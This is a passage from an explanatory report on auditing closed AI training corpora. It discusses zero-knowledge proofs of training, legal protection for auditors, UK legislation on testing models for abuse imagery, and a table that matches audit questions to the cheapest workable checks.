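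The researchers say their method cannot yet detect copyright violations. It also would not detect a thousand abuse images among billions of pictures, and it requires the developer to trust the auditor with its data and model. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a similar check for a public trust that would supply training data, but acknowledges that developers may be reluctant to hand over such records.

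Cryptography could in principle remove the need for that trust. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) applied this to training in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*. The developer publishes hashes that commit it to one dataset and one model, along with a proof that training on that dataset produced that model. An auditor can then ask any question that a program can answer, such as whether the dataset includes a certain photograph, and receive the answer with a proof that it is correct. This cost as little as $10 for a small recommendation model and $108 for an image classifier.

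This is not yet practical for a large language model. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that an earlier system took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a simple image model. At that speed, proving the 18,000 steps of the small GPT-2 run would take about six months, even if each step were no harder to prove than a VGG-11 step. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) still describes verifiable claims about how developers produced a model as a longer-term goal.

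Liang and colleagues describe an easier proof, in which a developer shows how well a finished model predicts texts chosen by an auditor. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the texts. The main calculations took about two minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof does not establish which data the model learned from, although an unusually low error on one text would be weak evidence that the model was trained on it. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a proof that ties a model to an approved dataset without checking each training step.

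### Legal protection for auditors

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and others proposed a safe harbour, under which AI companies would promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their models in good faith and report problems responsibly. This would help people who try to extract memorised text from a chatbot, but it would not give outsiders access to any company's training data. A company also cannot exempt auditors from criminal law on abuse images, which they can break just by looking at the images.

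Only legislation can give auditors legal protection when they search training data for child abuse images. In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can produce such images. Without that permission, a test that produces one could be a crime. The government presented the measure as a way to test models, and its announcement offered no clear protection for searching datasets for existing abuse images. University auditors would still need to work through child-protection organisations, as Thiel did.

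Legislators could ease companies' fear of lawsuits by protecting a company that invites a check, reports what it finds and promptly removes it. But broad immunity would be unfair to victims, since it could defeat lawsuits such as the one against xAI. A reasonable compromise would protect the act of checking but leave the company liable for abuse images it already knew about or failed to remove.

### The cheapest check for each question

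Few of the questions that auditors have asked about open datasets would require a company to publish its corpus.

| Question about a closed corpus | Cheapest useful arrangement | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does it contain known abuse images? | A child-protection organisation compares fingerprints | Altered and unlisted images |
| How much of it is hateful, pornographic or in the wrong language? | Approved readers examine a random sample | Rare material |
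| Who appears in the pictures? | Approved researchers label a random sample | Anything that appearance does not reveal |
| Does it contain working passwords? | The company runs a scanner such as TruffleHog and a regulator checks the log | Kinds of password that the scanner does not recognise |
| Does it contain a particular long text? | A public Bloom filter | Altered copies |
| Did the company crawl a particular site? | A public page for looking up domains | Copies on other sites |
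| Does a filter remove some groups' pages more often? | Auditors run their own test pages through the filter | How common such pages are in the corpus |
| Did the company use data it did not declare? | A regulator inspects its records and repeats parts of the training | Small additions |

The filter test doesn't require access to training data. An auditor could submit pairs of pages that differ in only one respect, such as dialect, and see whether the filter passes each one. A company worried that a rival would use the answers to copy its filter could limit the test to approved researchers and a few thousand pages. That many pages would be enough to reveal a large difference but probably too few to reproduce a good classifier.
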